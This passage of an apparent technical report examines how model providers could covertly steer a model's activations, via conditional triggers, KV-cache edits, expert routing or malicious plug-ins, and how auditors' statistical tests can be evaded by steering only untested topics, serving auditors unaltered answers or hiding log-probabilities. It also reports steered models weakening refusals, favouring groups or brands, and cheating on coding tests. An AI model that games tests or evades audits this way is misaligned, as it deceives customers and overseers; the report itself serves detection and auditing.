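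Conditional steering can't be reproduced by a fixed change, c, to the layer's bias. c would have to be zero when a customer asks about Roman history, because the detector doesn't fire and the activations must stay the same, but it would have to equal a·v when a customer asks about vacuum cleaners. Changing W as well doesn't help, because if the total change to the layer's output, ΔW·u + c, is zero for a sufficiently varied set of ordinary requests, it is zero for all requests. Clamping a feature usually can't be reproduced by changing W and the bias either, because the activity f typically has a cut-off at zero, which a linear step can't reproduce.

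A provider can still use different weights to imitate a conditional rule in the run-time code. Many networks contain units that output zero, or nearly zero, until their input passes a certain level, so a single unit can both detect a trigger and switch on a response to it. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work that converted steering into weight changes that take effect only when a trigger is present. Clean run-time code therefore doesn't prove that a model whose weights are secret treats every topic fairly.

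Weights can respond only to information that reaches the model, which usually doesn't include the customer's name, account, country or subscription unless the serving software writes it into the prompt. A provider that wants to slant the answers to one particular person without changing the prompt has to put the check for that person in the software around the model. An auditor who has examined only the weights can't rule this out.

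### Other ways to change the computation

The provider can edit the **KV cache**, which holds the keys and values that the engine has stored for earlier tokens. In the earlier attention example, the token "please" put 44.0% of its weight on "order". If someone added a vector to the stored value of "order", "please" would receive 44% of that vector. If someone instead changed the stored key so that the match score for "order" fell by 1, the weight would drop by about half, to 22.4%, even though the word "order" would still be in the model's context.

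Steering has to be applied again at each new token, but a single edit to the cache lasts as long as the engine uses the edited entry. If the engine reuses that entry for other customers' requests, the edit could affect their answers too. The cache doesn't always stay in the GPU's memory, as the release notes for vLLM 0.22.0 list support for moving it to a file system. To rule out changes to the computation, an auditor therefore has to consider the cache as well as the model and the code.

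Ordinary steering also alters the cache. Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream, so steering the prompt's tokens changes the entries that all later layers store. Even if the provider then stops steering, the rest of the answer still depends on the changed entries.

**Expert routing.** In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, many layers have a large number of small networks, called experts, instead of a single MLP. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring few process it. A provider can change which experts are used by adjusting these scores, leaving every expert's weights unchanged. Suppose three experts score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, and the model uses the top two, weighting their outputs by a softmax over their scores. The first two experts contribute 62% and 38% of the result. If the provider's code adds 0.2 to the third expert's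 score, that expert replaces the second and contributes 40%. To change a particular behaviour this way, the provider would first need to learn which experts matter for it, perhaps by comparing which ones the model uses on contrasting texts.

**Skipped layers.** Because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, the code can skip a layer and pass the stream to the next one. Skipping four layers out of 32 saves about an eighth of the computation in the layers, so a provider has a financial reason to do it. In the two-option example, suppose those four layers contributed 0.6 of the 1.0 difference between "Alder" and "Birch". Skipping them would reduce the difference to 0.4 and the probability of "Alder" from 73% to 60%. The real effect would be harder to predict, because the changed stream would also change the results of later layers.

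**Lower precision.** A provider can round activations or cached values more coarsely while it runs the model, even if the weight file is the official one. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, and four bits only 16. For values between −1 and 1, going from eight bits to four widens the gap between neighbouring levels from about 0.008 to 0.133. The rounding errors don't favour any particular product, so lower precision is more likely to explain a loss of accuracy than a new preference for the Birch.

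With **logit bias**, the code adds a number to the logit of a chosen token after the last layer. Adding 1.5 to "Birch" in the two-option example gives 38% and 62%, the same result as steering. But because this method acts on a word rather than an idea, it would also make "Birch" more likely in a sentence that criticizes the product or in an answer about trees. It supplies no new arguments for buying the Birch, although the model may invent some once it has written the name. Steering at a middle layer can change both the recommendation and the reasons for it.

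The provider also controls sampling, the step where the engine picks a token from the probabilities, and some changes to this step are harmless. One post listed on vLLM's *speculative decoding* page explains how the engine implements a watermark called Gumbel-max. The method adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. With the right kind of random numbers, this selects each token with exactly its original probability. If the numbers come from a secret key, whoever holds the key can later recognize the text. The watermark can change the answer a customer gets on a particular occasion, but not how often each answer would come up over many keys.

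A provider can deliberately alter the model's token probabilities to stop rivals from distilling it. The provider estimates how much each candidate token would hinder another model trained on it, then makes the more harmful candidates more likely. Suppose there are two ways to phrase the next step of a solution, with probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the second would be worse for a rival's model to learn from. Multiplying the second phrasing's odds by 1.65 changes the probabilities to 43% and 57%. Both phrasings may be correct, and an ordinary reader wouldn't notice the change. But all customers receive the altered text, and a stronger adjustment would start to select wrong steps. If the provider doesn't disclose this practice, the practice meets this report's definition of an integrity attack, even though most customers are not its target.

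### Steering in ordinary serving software

Providers can make these changes with standard tools. PyTorch, a widely used framework for running neural networks, lets programmers attach a function called a hook to any layer. The hook runs whenever the layer finishes and can read or replace the layer's output. Herbster and colleagues used hooks for their steering experiments.

Production systems are harder to modify because they process many requests together, split large models across several GPUs and rely on prepared sequences of GPU instructions for speed. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard version of vLLM doesn't let users read or change a model's internal states. The paper's plug-in, developed at IBM, adds this ability to vLLM's normal server. A configuration file sets the steering method, strength, layers and vector, and the operator can override these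 settings for each request. Ko and colleagues say the plug-in slows the model only slightly because it keeps the prepared GPU instructions.

The steering plug-in has a legitimate use. If a provider discovers a fault in a deployed model, taking it offline for retraining would disrupt everyone who depends on it, whereas steering can correct its behaviour while it keeps running. The plug-in can also pass activations to detectors that look for hallucinations or for malicious instructions hidden in a document. The same package could thus supply both the detector and the intervention for a conditional steering system. Developers of secret models write or adapt their own software, and Anthropic's cybersecurity probe is already a detector of this kind.

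A provider can steer one customer's answers and not another's, even when it processes both requests in the same batch on the same GPU. *vLLM-Lens*, another plug-in, does this by using the engine's records of which tokens belong to which request and steering only the relevant ones. According to its PyPI page, the software can also send a steering vector over the internet as part of a request. Its developers ran it on models with up to a trillion parameters. They read activations in those tests and did not steer, but reading and steering both work on the residual stream.

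Steering takes little computing time. With the EasySteer toolkit, adding a vector at all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced the number of tokens per second by 12.3% for short outputs and 6.5% for long ones when the engine processed requests in batches. The test used vectors of zeros, so the text stayed the same and only the speed changed. Most of the slowdown must come from the surrounding software, because steering adds only 4,096 numbers per token at a typical layer with activations of that size, while the layer itself multiplies by roughly 200 million weights. The toolkit also comes with ready-made vectors for eight kinds of use, including style, safety and factual knowledge. In one demonstration, steering makes a model output that the capital of the UK is Paris.

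This convenience also creates a risk for honest providers. Yan and colleagues audited eight open-source steering libraries, including EasySteer and vLLM-Lens. They found no digital signatures or hash checks to show whether someone had tampered with a plug-in, and no limits on which layers a plug-in could read or change. A provider could install a malicious plug-in and serve biased answers without knowing it. The customer would get the same bad advice as in an integrity attack by the provider, even though the provider didn't intend it. Yan and colleagues also found that the libraries kept no logs of what plug-ins did and didn't monitor the residual stream for anomalies. Unless a provider keeps its own records, it may be unable to tell an auditor which answers a plug-in changed.

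## How much can hidden steering change before the answers look wrong?

Researchers have steered small open-weight models to mention a chosen brand in about four-fifths of their answers, up from a third, and to favour one group of people over another. Steering often also makes the text worse, for instance vaguer or more contradictory. The harm varies a lot between models and methods, and in some experiments the researchers found no damage on their measures even though steering had changed the answers.

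### Less truthful answers

Wang and Shu's Trojan Activation Attack is the oldest of these experiments. They compared a chat model's activations with those of a second model, usually one without its safety training, and added the difference to the chat model's activations. They chose how much of the difference to add by weighing the size of the effect against perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled text usually has high perplexity.

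Researchers tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Across both models and two prompt formats, steering lowered the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by an average of 10.7 percentage points. The largest drop, from 25.2% to 7.8%, was in Vicuna with multiple-choice prompts. Customers would notice that change, because the share of informative answers also fell, from 55% to about 8%, so the model hardly ever answered the question. With open-ended prompts, Llama 2's share of truthful and informative answers fell from 65.5% to 55.3%. That would be harder to spot, because 70% of its answers were still informative, compared with 74% before.

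Wang and Shu also measured the tone of Llama 2's text about political ideologies, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering lowered the score for capitalism only from 0.95 to 0.81, but it lowered the score for socialism from 0.63 to −0.11, so the gap between them nearly tripled. These figures are rough because the sample had only about ten prompts per ideology. Wang and Shu were trying to upset the balance between groups in general, not to promote capitalism, so a provider that steers for one purpose could introduce a political slant by accident. In other tests, steering weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests.

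### Favouring one group of people

Hashmi and colleagues tried to make a model favour a particular group. In their scenario, an attacker has compromised part of the provider's serving software, but a provider could do the same thing itself. Their main model was LLaDA-8B, one of the diffusion models described earlier, in which the code can adjust the steering strength between predictions.

The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias. Each describes two people, such as two job applicants with unknown qualifications, without giving enough information to choose between them, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. The researchers used 400 questions, each with the answers in three different orders, for a total of 1,200 prompts. They measured the gap between how often the model picked the person from the favoured group and how often it picked the other person.

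Without steering, LLaDA-8B picked the Black person 12.8% of the time and the other person 11.0%, a gap of 1.8 points. Steering towards the Black person raised these figures to about 30% and 14%, a gap of 16.7 points. Correct answers fell from 76.3% to 48.1%, and invalid outputs rose from 0% to 7.8%.

An output counts as invalid if it doesn't begin with an answer letter, even if it makes sense. On a second test, about social stigma, this rule rejected 17.4% of the steered outputs, but a rule that also accepted the exact text of an answer rejected only 1.4%. A customer would therefore have understood most of the outputs that the first rule rejected.

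The researchers also tried fixed strengths, other groups and two more diffusion models. None of the models produced invalid outputs without steering.

| Model and favoured group | Strength | Gap, in points | "Can't tell" answers | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, Black | Adjusted | 1.8 → 16.7 | 76.3% → 48.1% | 7.8% |
| LLaDA-8B, Black | Fixed | 1.8 → 4.6 | 76.3% → 32.6% | 2.3% |
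| LLaDA-8B, Arab | Adjusted | −0.2 → 22.3 | 69.8% → 16.0% | 9.7% |
| LLaDA-8B, Arab | Fixed | −0.2 → 12.8 | 69.8% → 44.1% | 0.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, old | Adjusted | −5.5 → 31.8 | 50.2% → 9.9% | 9.3% |
| LLaDA-MoE, Black | Fixed | 3.0 → 25.6 | 66.7% → 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Dream-7B, Black | Adjusted | 3.3 → 7.5 | 58.7% → 58.3% | 0.0% |

When steered at a fixed strength, LLaDA-8B guessed far more often but hardly favoured the Black person, because its picks of the other person rose almost as much. For Arab people, the same strength worked much better and produced no invalid outputs.

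Hashmi and colleagues suggest that auditors look for fewer "can't tell" answers and more invalid outputs, which they describe as an easy-to-check signature of the attack. This signature wasn't dependable in their own results. LLaDA-MoE still produced no invalid outputs despite a gap of 25.6 points, and Dream-7B showed neither sign, although its bias grew by only 4.2 points.

Much of the attack's effect on LLaDA-8B depended on the order of the answers. The gap was 39.5 points when the favoured answer was option A but averaged 5.3 points when it was B or C. The code also had to know in advance which letter stood for the favoured group. Steering towards Asian, Latino or white people made more than 15% of outputs invalid, and the researchers counted those attempts as failures. They did not test free-form answers. An ordinary model chooses each token after a single prediction, so a provider couldn't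 adjust the steering strength in the same way, but it could still use a fixed strength.

### Favouring one brand

A customer asking which vacuum cleaner to buy might worry more about commercial bias. Yan and colleagues tested their brand-promoting plug-in on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on six brands, including Pepsi, Nike and Tesla. The published percentages imply that they asked 45 neutral consumer questions per brand. On average across the 30 combinations of model and brand, the plug-in raised the share of answers mentioning the brand from 33% to 82%.

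Because an answer can mention a brand without recommending it, the researchers also recorded whether the answers that mentioned the brand were positive. Without the plug-in, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned Pepsi in 16 of 45 answers, 3 of them positive. With the plug-in, it mentioned Pepsi in 40, 36 of them positive.

Yan and colleagues report no significant change in perplexity, so each answer would probably have read normally. But in one case, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned Nike in all 45 answers, up from 22, and that pattern would be obvious to anyone who asked many questions.

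A version of the plug-in that only promoted brands also weakened refusals in some of the models. The full version, which switches between promoting the brand and performing the plug-in's advertised safety function, did not. Switching can therefore remove a side effect that might have revealed the steering.

### Damage to the rest of the text

Normal perplexity shows only that a text is fluent. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that perplexity might miss. They steered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters towards and away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Another language model then scored the steered and unsteered answers on 15 aspects of the writing. Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and aspect, 424 showed a statistically significant change.

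Steered answers were significantly more ambiguous in 94% of the tests and more contradictory in 91%. They gave less evidence for their claims in 49% of the tests, but more in 33%. None of the 15 aspects correlated strongly with perplexity (the highest correlation was 0.38), so the perplexity checks in the two earlier attacks could have missed these changes.

These marks are harder for a customer to find than for a researcher, because the judge compared each steered answer with the same model's unsteered answer, which a customer doesn't have. The judge also agreed only moderately with a human annotator on most aspects.

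A provider could try to repair the damage with a second vector. Adarsh and colleagues used one to push a single affected aspect, such as formality or depth of reasoning, back towards normal. Where steering had moved an aspect's score from one extreme to the other, this restored the original score 78% of the time, and about 93% of the repaired answers kept the intended behaviour. But they tried it on only six aspects, which did not include ambiguity or contradiction, the two most consistent signs of steering. The second vector fixed repetition in less than half of cases. They read 484 of the successful repairs themselves and found that about a quarter still had some defect, most often repetition.

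*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found more obvious damage. The average coherence score was 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. Steering worked about as well as prompting, or better, for personality traits and harmful dispositions. It did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires factual knowledge. The paper also judged steering unsuitable for tasks that need precise formatting.

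*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods on two models and found that no activation steering method offered a better trade-off between intended effect and side effects than prompting did. Both kinds of effect generally grew with steering strength. A provider that cared only about results might therefore do just as well with a hidden instruction. But a model can repeat a hidden instruction to a customer, as GPT-5 mini did with its date, whereas a steering vector contains no words to repeat.

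Steering is also unreliable from one question to the next. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same vector succeeded on some inputs but failed or had the opposite effect on others. A vector meant to promote the Birch could lead some customers to the Alder instead. Herbster and colleagues note that nearly all tests of steering use a single message rather than a conversation, and cite evidence that such tests overestimate steering's effect.

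Better methods may reduce these problems. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) presents COAST, a method that calculates the least disruptive way to steer a model by a chosen amount in a chosen direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread, and the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of them. The study still found a way to predict, before any steering, which side effects would be largest. These forecasts are meant to help with safety checks, but a dishonest provider could use them to choose a vector whose side effects customers are unlikely to notice.

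### Tampered vectors from someone else

Besides the risk of a malicious plug-in, an honest provider might unknowingly use a steering vector, or example texts for making one, that someone else has tampered with. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) found that a shared vector can work as advertised and pass a check of its origin while also weakening the model's refusals.

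Oozeer, Namjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, measured how much corrupted data steering can tolerate. They made vectors for six behaviours in three models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, each from 800 pairs of texts, and replaced some of the pairs with corrupted ones. Steering mostly still worked when up to 10–20% of the pairs were corrupted, and random gibberish did little harm even in larger amounts. The worst results came from pairs that consistently showed some other behaviour, because the vector could then produce that behaviour as well.

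A steering vector is usually the difference between two averages, so a group of unusual examples can distort it. Oozeer and colleagues replaced the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to examples far from the centre. This protected against most kinds of corruption and had almost no effect on clean data, but it failed against one coordinated kind. Most of the other robust averages they tried didn't help. A provider that uses other people's vectors therefore also needs to test them on questions unrelated to their advertised purpose.

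### Larger models and smaller biases

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading hosted models. The limited evidence on larger models doesn't suggest that size protects them. Wang and Shu's attack lowered the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 10 to 11.6 points, about as much as it lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter version.

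Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides the best evidence from a commercial model. The researchers found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to emotions, and gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Steering it towards desperation made it cheat more often, by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem.

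Steering away from calm increased cheating by about as much, but it also filled the text with outbursts in capital letters. With the desperation vector, some of the cheating answers showed no emotion, and their reasoning looked methodical. The same change in behaviour can therefore be obvious with one vector and hard to see with another. A customer could still discover that the code didn't work by testing it on new inputs.

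There is no such test for bad advice about suppliers. In another experiment, Anthropic asked the same model to choose between pairs of activities and steered it while it read one of the options. Steering with positive emotions made it more likely to choose that option. Anthropic did not test commercial recommendations, but if this also works for companies, a provider could favour one supplier by steering only while the model reads about that supplier.

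A provider might also want a much smaller effect than the ones in these studies. Suppose the model is evenly split between recommending the Alder and the Birch. Shifting the difference in their logits by 0.2 in the Birch's favor would raise its share from 50% to 55%. Each answer would look normal, but the model would recommend the Birch to 50,000 more customers out of every million.

A push that small would probably do less damage to the text, because side effects generally grow with strength. One exception is the extra metaphors in steered text, which Adarsh and colleagues found stayed at roughly the same level across the strengths they tried. None of these experiments looked for the weakest push that could still change what customers buy, so we can't tell from them whether it would leave any signs in the text.

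## Can a customer detect a change from the answers alone?

A customer can detect some changes from the answers alone, but usually only by collecting many and comparing them with answers from the unaltered model. One answer proves little, because in the two-option example the unsteered model recommended the Birch 27% of the time, against 62% with strong steering. Comparing greedy answers word for word doesn't work either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the same open-weight models as several hosts and found no exact matches between their answers and the hosts' across 100 prompts. Auditors therefore use statistical tests to check whether the provider's answers and those from a reference run could have come from the same probability distribution.

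Suppose an auditor has run the original model often enough to know that it recommends the Birch 27% of the time. The auditor asks the provider the same question 20 times and raises an alarm if at least 10 answers recommend the Birch. An honest provider would set off the alarm 2.4% of the time (the test's false-positive rate), and the steered model would set it off 91% of the time (its power). A smaller bias takes more answers to detect. The auditor would need about 1,100 to catch a shift from 50% to 55% with 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

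This auditor already knows which question to ask and which word to count. To detect an unknown change, an auditor has to compare whole texts.

### Comparing whole texts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test on a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The auditor sends the same prompts to the reference model and the provider, then scores the similarity of every pair of answers to the same prompt:

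MMD = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the provider's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same distribution, two answers from different groups are on average as similar as two from the same group, and the MMD is close to zero. In the vacuum cleaner example, let the similarity be 1 if two answers recommend the same product and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.606, and two steered answers agree with probability 0.38² + 0.62² = 0.529. A reference answer and a steered answer agree with probability 0.73 × 0.38 + 0.27 × 0.62 = 0.445. The MMD is therefore 0.606 + 0.529 − 2 × 0.445, or about 0.245.

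This all-or-nothing similarity works when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare which tools an AI agent chooses. But two long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which both had the same token. To check whether a distance could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

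The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, using 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each and a false-positive rate of 5%. It also had more than 50% power against a model fine-tuned on computer code for only 42 steps, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Changing a model's weights for one purpose can therefore detectably change its answers on unrelated topics.

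In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model served by a particular host. They compared each endpoint's answers with those from Meta's published weights at two common numerical precisions, and flagged the endpoint only if its answers differed from both. They flagged eleven, when the test's 1% false-positive rate would produce fewer than one by chance. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company, as the paper discloses.

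### Ranking one answer per prompt

A provider might notice a customer asking the same question ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending each prompt to the provider only once and using prompts from real conversations.

For each prompt, the auditor also collects 100 answers from the reference model. The reference model then scores all 101 answers by how unlikely their tokens are. At each position, it ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least likely, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer whose four tokens had ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 would score (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27.

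Next, the auditor calculates the fraction of the reference answers that score lower than the provider's, breaking ties at random. If 80 of the 100 score lower, the fraction is 0.80. For an honest provider, every value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so the fractions from 100 prompts should be spread evenly over that range. If the provider's model tends to choose less likely words than the reference model, the fractions cluster near 1. The auditor measures the unevenness with a standard statistical test (Cramér–von Mises).

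Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with the MMD test, allowing each 100 calls to the provider. They varied the share of requests answered by the altered model from none to all, and averaged each test's power (its detection rate) over that range. Against a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 39% and the MMD test 21%. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both averaged less than 10%, little better than the 5% expected from false alarms alone. The rank test did much better, at 86% to 90%, when the provider had added a hidden prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

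They also checked for false alarms by running the same three models on a different type of GPU. At an intended false-positive rate of 5%, the rank test wrongly flagged 6% to 9% of these runs and the MMD test 8% to 14%. An auditor whose hardware differs from the provider's should therefore expect somewhat more false alarms than the intended rate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that both tests compare distributions rather than checking a particular answer by replaying it with the same random seed.

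### Using log-probabilities

A log-probability shows how close the model came to choosing a word, even if it chose a different one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one token of output. The test sends the prompt "x" repeatedly, averages the log-probability of each likely first token, and compares these averages with those from another endpoint or an earlier date. The test statistic is the average absolute difference.

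In the two-option example, the log-probabilities of "Alder" and "Birch" are −0.31 and −1.31 without steering, and −0.97 and −0.48 with it. Steering changes them by 0.66 and 0.83, which gives a statistic of about 0.74. The auditor again shuffles the samples to test whether numerical noise could explain the difference.

The researchers tried their test on 290 altered copies of five small models, some fine-tuned and others with weights removed or random noise added. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 and the MMD test scored 0.670. The researchers' test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Using it on an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The main obstacle is that the test needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned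 them.

### How a provider can avoid detection

A provider can choose a change that is hard to detect in text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies. With 10,000 examples of each version, the classifiers did no better than guessing. The MMD test had less than 20% power against 8-bit copies of the smaller models they tried, and usually about 5%. These findings conflict with Gao and colleagues' more encouraging results on quantization but agree with the low figures that Zhu and colleagues report for 8-bit models. Auditors therefore can't rely on these tests to detect mild quantization.

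A provider can also use the altered model for only some requests, chosen at random. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate. The test loses power because the MMD shrinks to s² times its full value when a share s of the answers comes from the altered model. In the vacuum cleaner example, steering a fifth of the answers raises the Birch's share from 27% to 34%, but the MMD is only 0.0098, which is 4% of the 0.245 it reaches when every answer is steered.

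A provider can also recognize fixed test questions, such as public benchmarks or "What model are you?", and answer them with the advertised model. Benchmarks can miss a substitution even if the provider doesn't do this. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge benchmark and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Ordinary-looking prompts are harder to recognize, but Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked.

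The provider also decides whether to return log-probabilities. In March 2025, Amazon Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic returned none, according to a survey by Cai and colleagues. Log-probabilities gave the strongest evidence of any software method in their study, but a provider that wants to hide a change can turn them off.

### How often is it the wrong model?

The clearest recent evidence comes from a study of resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They then tested eight models at each of three popular services, or 24 endpoints in all.

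Fingerprinting identifies a model by sending it a fixed set of questions and finding the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the endpoints tested (45.8%) matched a different model from the one named. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did. At two of the services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

Zhang and colleagues measured the method's errors on six endpoints that they set up themselves, three honest and three not. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the honest trials and missed 5% of the substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At a false-positive rate of 3%, fingerprinting should flag about one of 24 honest endpoints, so false positives are unlikely to account for all eleven. But the researchers picked the three services partly for their popularity, and they don't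 extend the result to the other 14. The result is even weaker evidence about official services or established hosts.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three services, but it averaged about 37% on medical exam questions there, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. The researchers could not establish why.

Passing a test for differences is weak evidence too, because the sample may have been too small to reveal one. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) adapts the MMD to test for equivalence instead. The test assumes that the distributions differ by more than a chosen margin, and the auditor needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. Rejecting it could show that a provider's answers stay within that margin of the reference on the tested prompts, but not on others.

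### Would these tests catch steering?

The experiments above used quantized, fine-tuned, watermarked or substituted models, or hidden prompts, but not steering. They therefore give only indirect evidence about it.

Steering that affects every request should be detectable if it is strong enough. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a bias in the weights, and log-probability tracking can detect very small weight changes. A text-only method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) also looks promising, because it uses prompts for which two or more first tokens are nearly tied, and steering has the most effect on such prompts.

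The method finds these prompts by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce different first tokens. The auditor samples the kept prompts again later. If the model hasn't changed, the first token should still vary among the same candidates. If the model has changed, even slightly, one of those candidates will probably come first every time. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change to the weights becomes almost impossible to detect when one token is more likely than the rest, but very easy to detect when the top tokens are exactly equally likely. On most of the commercial services, finding enough of these prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests, and the method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only test.

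None of these tests can detect conditional steering if its detector doesn't fire on the test prompts. A provider that steers only shopping advice would process the letter "x" and the Wikipedia extracts with the unmodified model. The answers would come from the unmodified model's distribution, so the test's power would equal its false-positive rate however many of these prompts the auditor sent. Fine-tuning on code, by contrast, was visible on Wikipedia prompts because it changed the weights used for every request.

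### Rare and targeted changes

Anthropic estimated that its hidden limit on Fable 5 would affect 0.03% of traffic. If an auditor sends n random requests and each has a probability p of triggering the change, the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). With p = 0.0003, that is about 10,000 requests.

| Share of the auditor's requests that trigger the change | Requests for a 95% chance of meeting it once |
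|---|---|
| 0.03% | 9,985 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 30% | 9 |

On average, 10,000 requests would produce three altered answers, but nothing would mark them as altered. If the auditor checked each answer with a test that wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, the test would flag about 100 honest answers and at most a few altered ones. Testing all the answers together wouldn't help either, because with only 0.03% of them altered, the MMD would be about an eleven-millionth of what it would be if all were altered.

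An auditor who suspects a particular topic can do much better. If the provider steers every question about vacuum cleaners, the 20 questions from the start of this section give 91% power, however small a share of the provider's traffic such questions make up. But the auditor has to guess the topic and word the questions so that they trigger the provider's detector.

If the provider instead targets particular users, an auditor whose account isn't targeted gets unaltered answers on every topic, so p is zero and no number of requests will reveal the change. Only the targeted customer, or someone with access to that customer's account, can collect the altered answers. A provider could also do the reverse and single out known auditors to receive unaltered answers, which is known as parallel serving.

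### Comparing accounts, routes and dates

An outsider who has no reference run for a secret model can still use the same tests to compare the service's answers across accounts, access routes (such as buying directly or through a cloud company that resells the model) or dates.

A customer who suspects targeting could ask someone with no connection to the company to send the same questions at the same time from another account. This takes more answers than a comparison with a known model, because the customer has to estimate both distributions. To distinguish 27% from 62% about as reliably as before, the customer would need roughly 40 answers from each account. Distinguishing 50% from 55% would take about 2,200 from each.

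These comparisons can't reveal a bias that both samples share. If the developer has favoured the Birch for every customer since the model's release, answers from all accounts and dates will look alike. If it introduced the bias later, a customer can find it only if they saved enough answers from before the change.

Regular testing also produces more false alarms. An auditor who tested an endpoint every hour at a 5% false-positive rate would get about 440 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule when they tracked log-probabilities at 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. They counted a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. They found none at OpenAI's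 19 endpoints.

The researchers asked some of the providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without an explanation from the provider, a customer can't tell from the statistics whether the cause was steering, a new GPU, a software update, a revised prompt or a different model.

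A detected difference can have a trivial cause. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged it every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. Serious differences can also be accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's servers in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who noticed the decline could reasonably have complained, but could not have told from the answers whether Anthropic had caused it on purpose.

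## Can the model, or its activations, reveal that it is being steered?

Steering is easier to detect in a model's activations than in its answers, and researchers have trained some models to report steering when asked. But a customer can't see the activations, and the provider controls what the model reports, so the provider's own staff are best placed to use either kind of evidence.

### States that no prompt can produce

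If an auditor finds that a model's activations don't match the customer's prompt, the provider might say that it only added a hidden instruction. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under certain assumptions, no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered state. "Non-surjective" means that prompts can't produce every possible state.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. The activations these prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering adds a vector v to one of these points, and the result could imitate the effect of another prompt only if it landed exactly on another of the points.

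The proof measures the squared distance between a steered state, r + v, and the natural state r′ of some other prompt:

g = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

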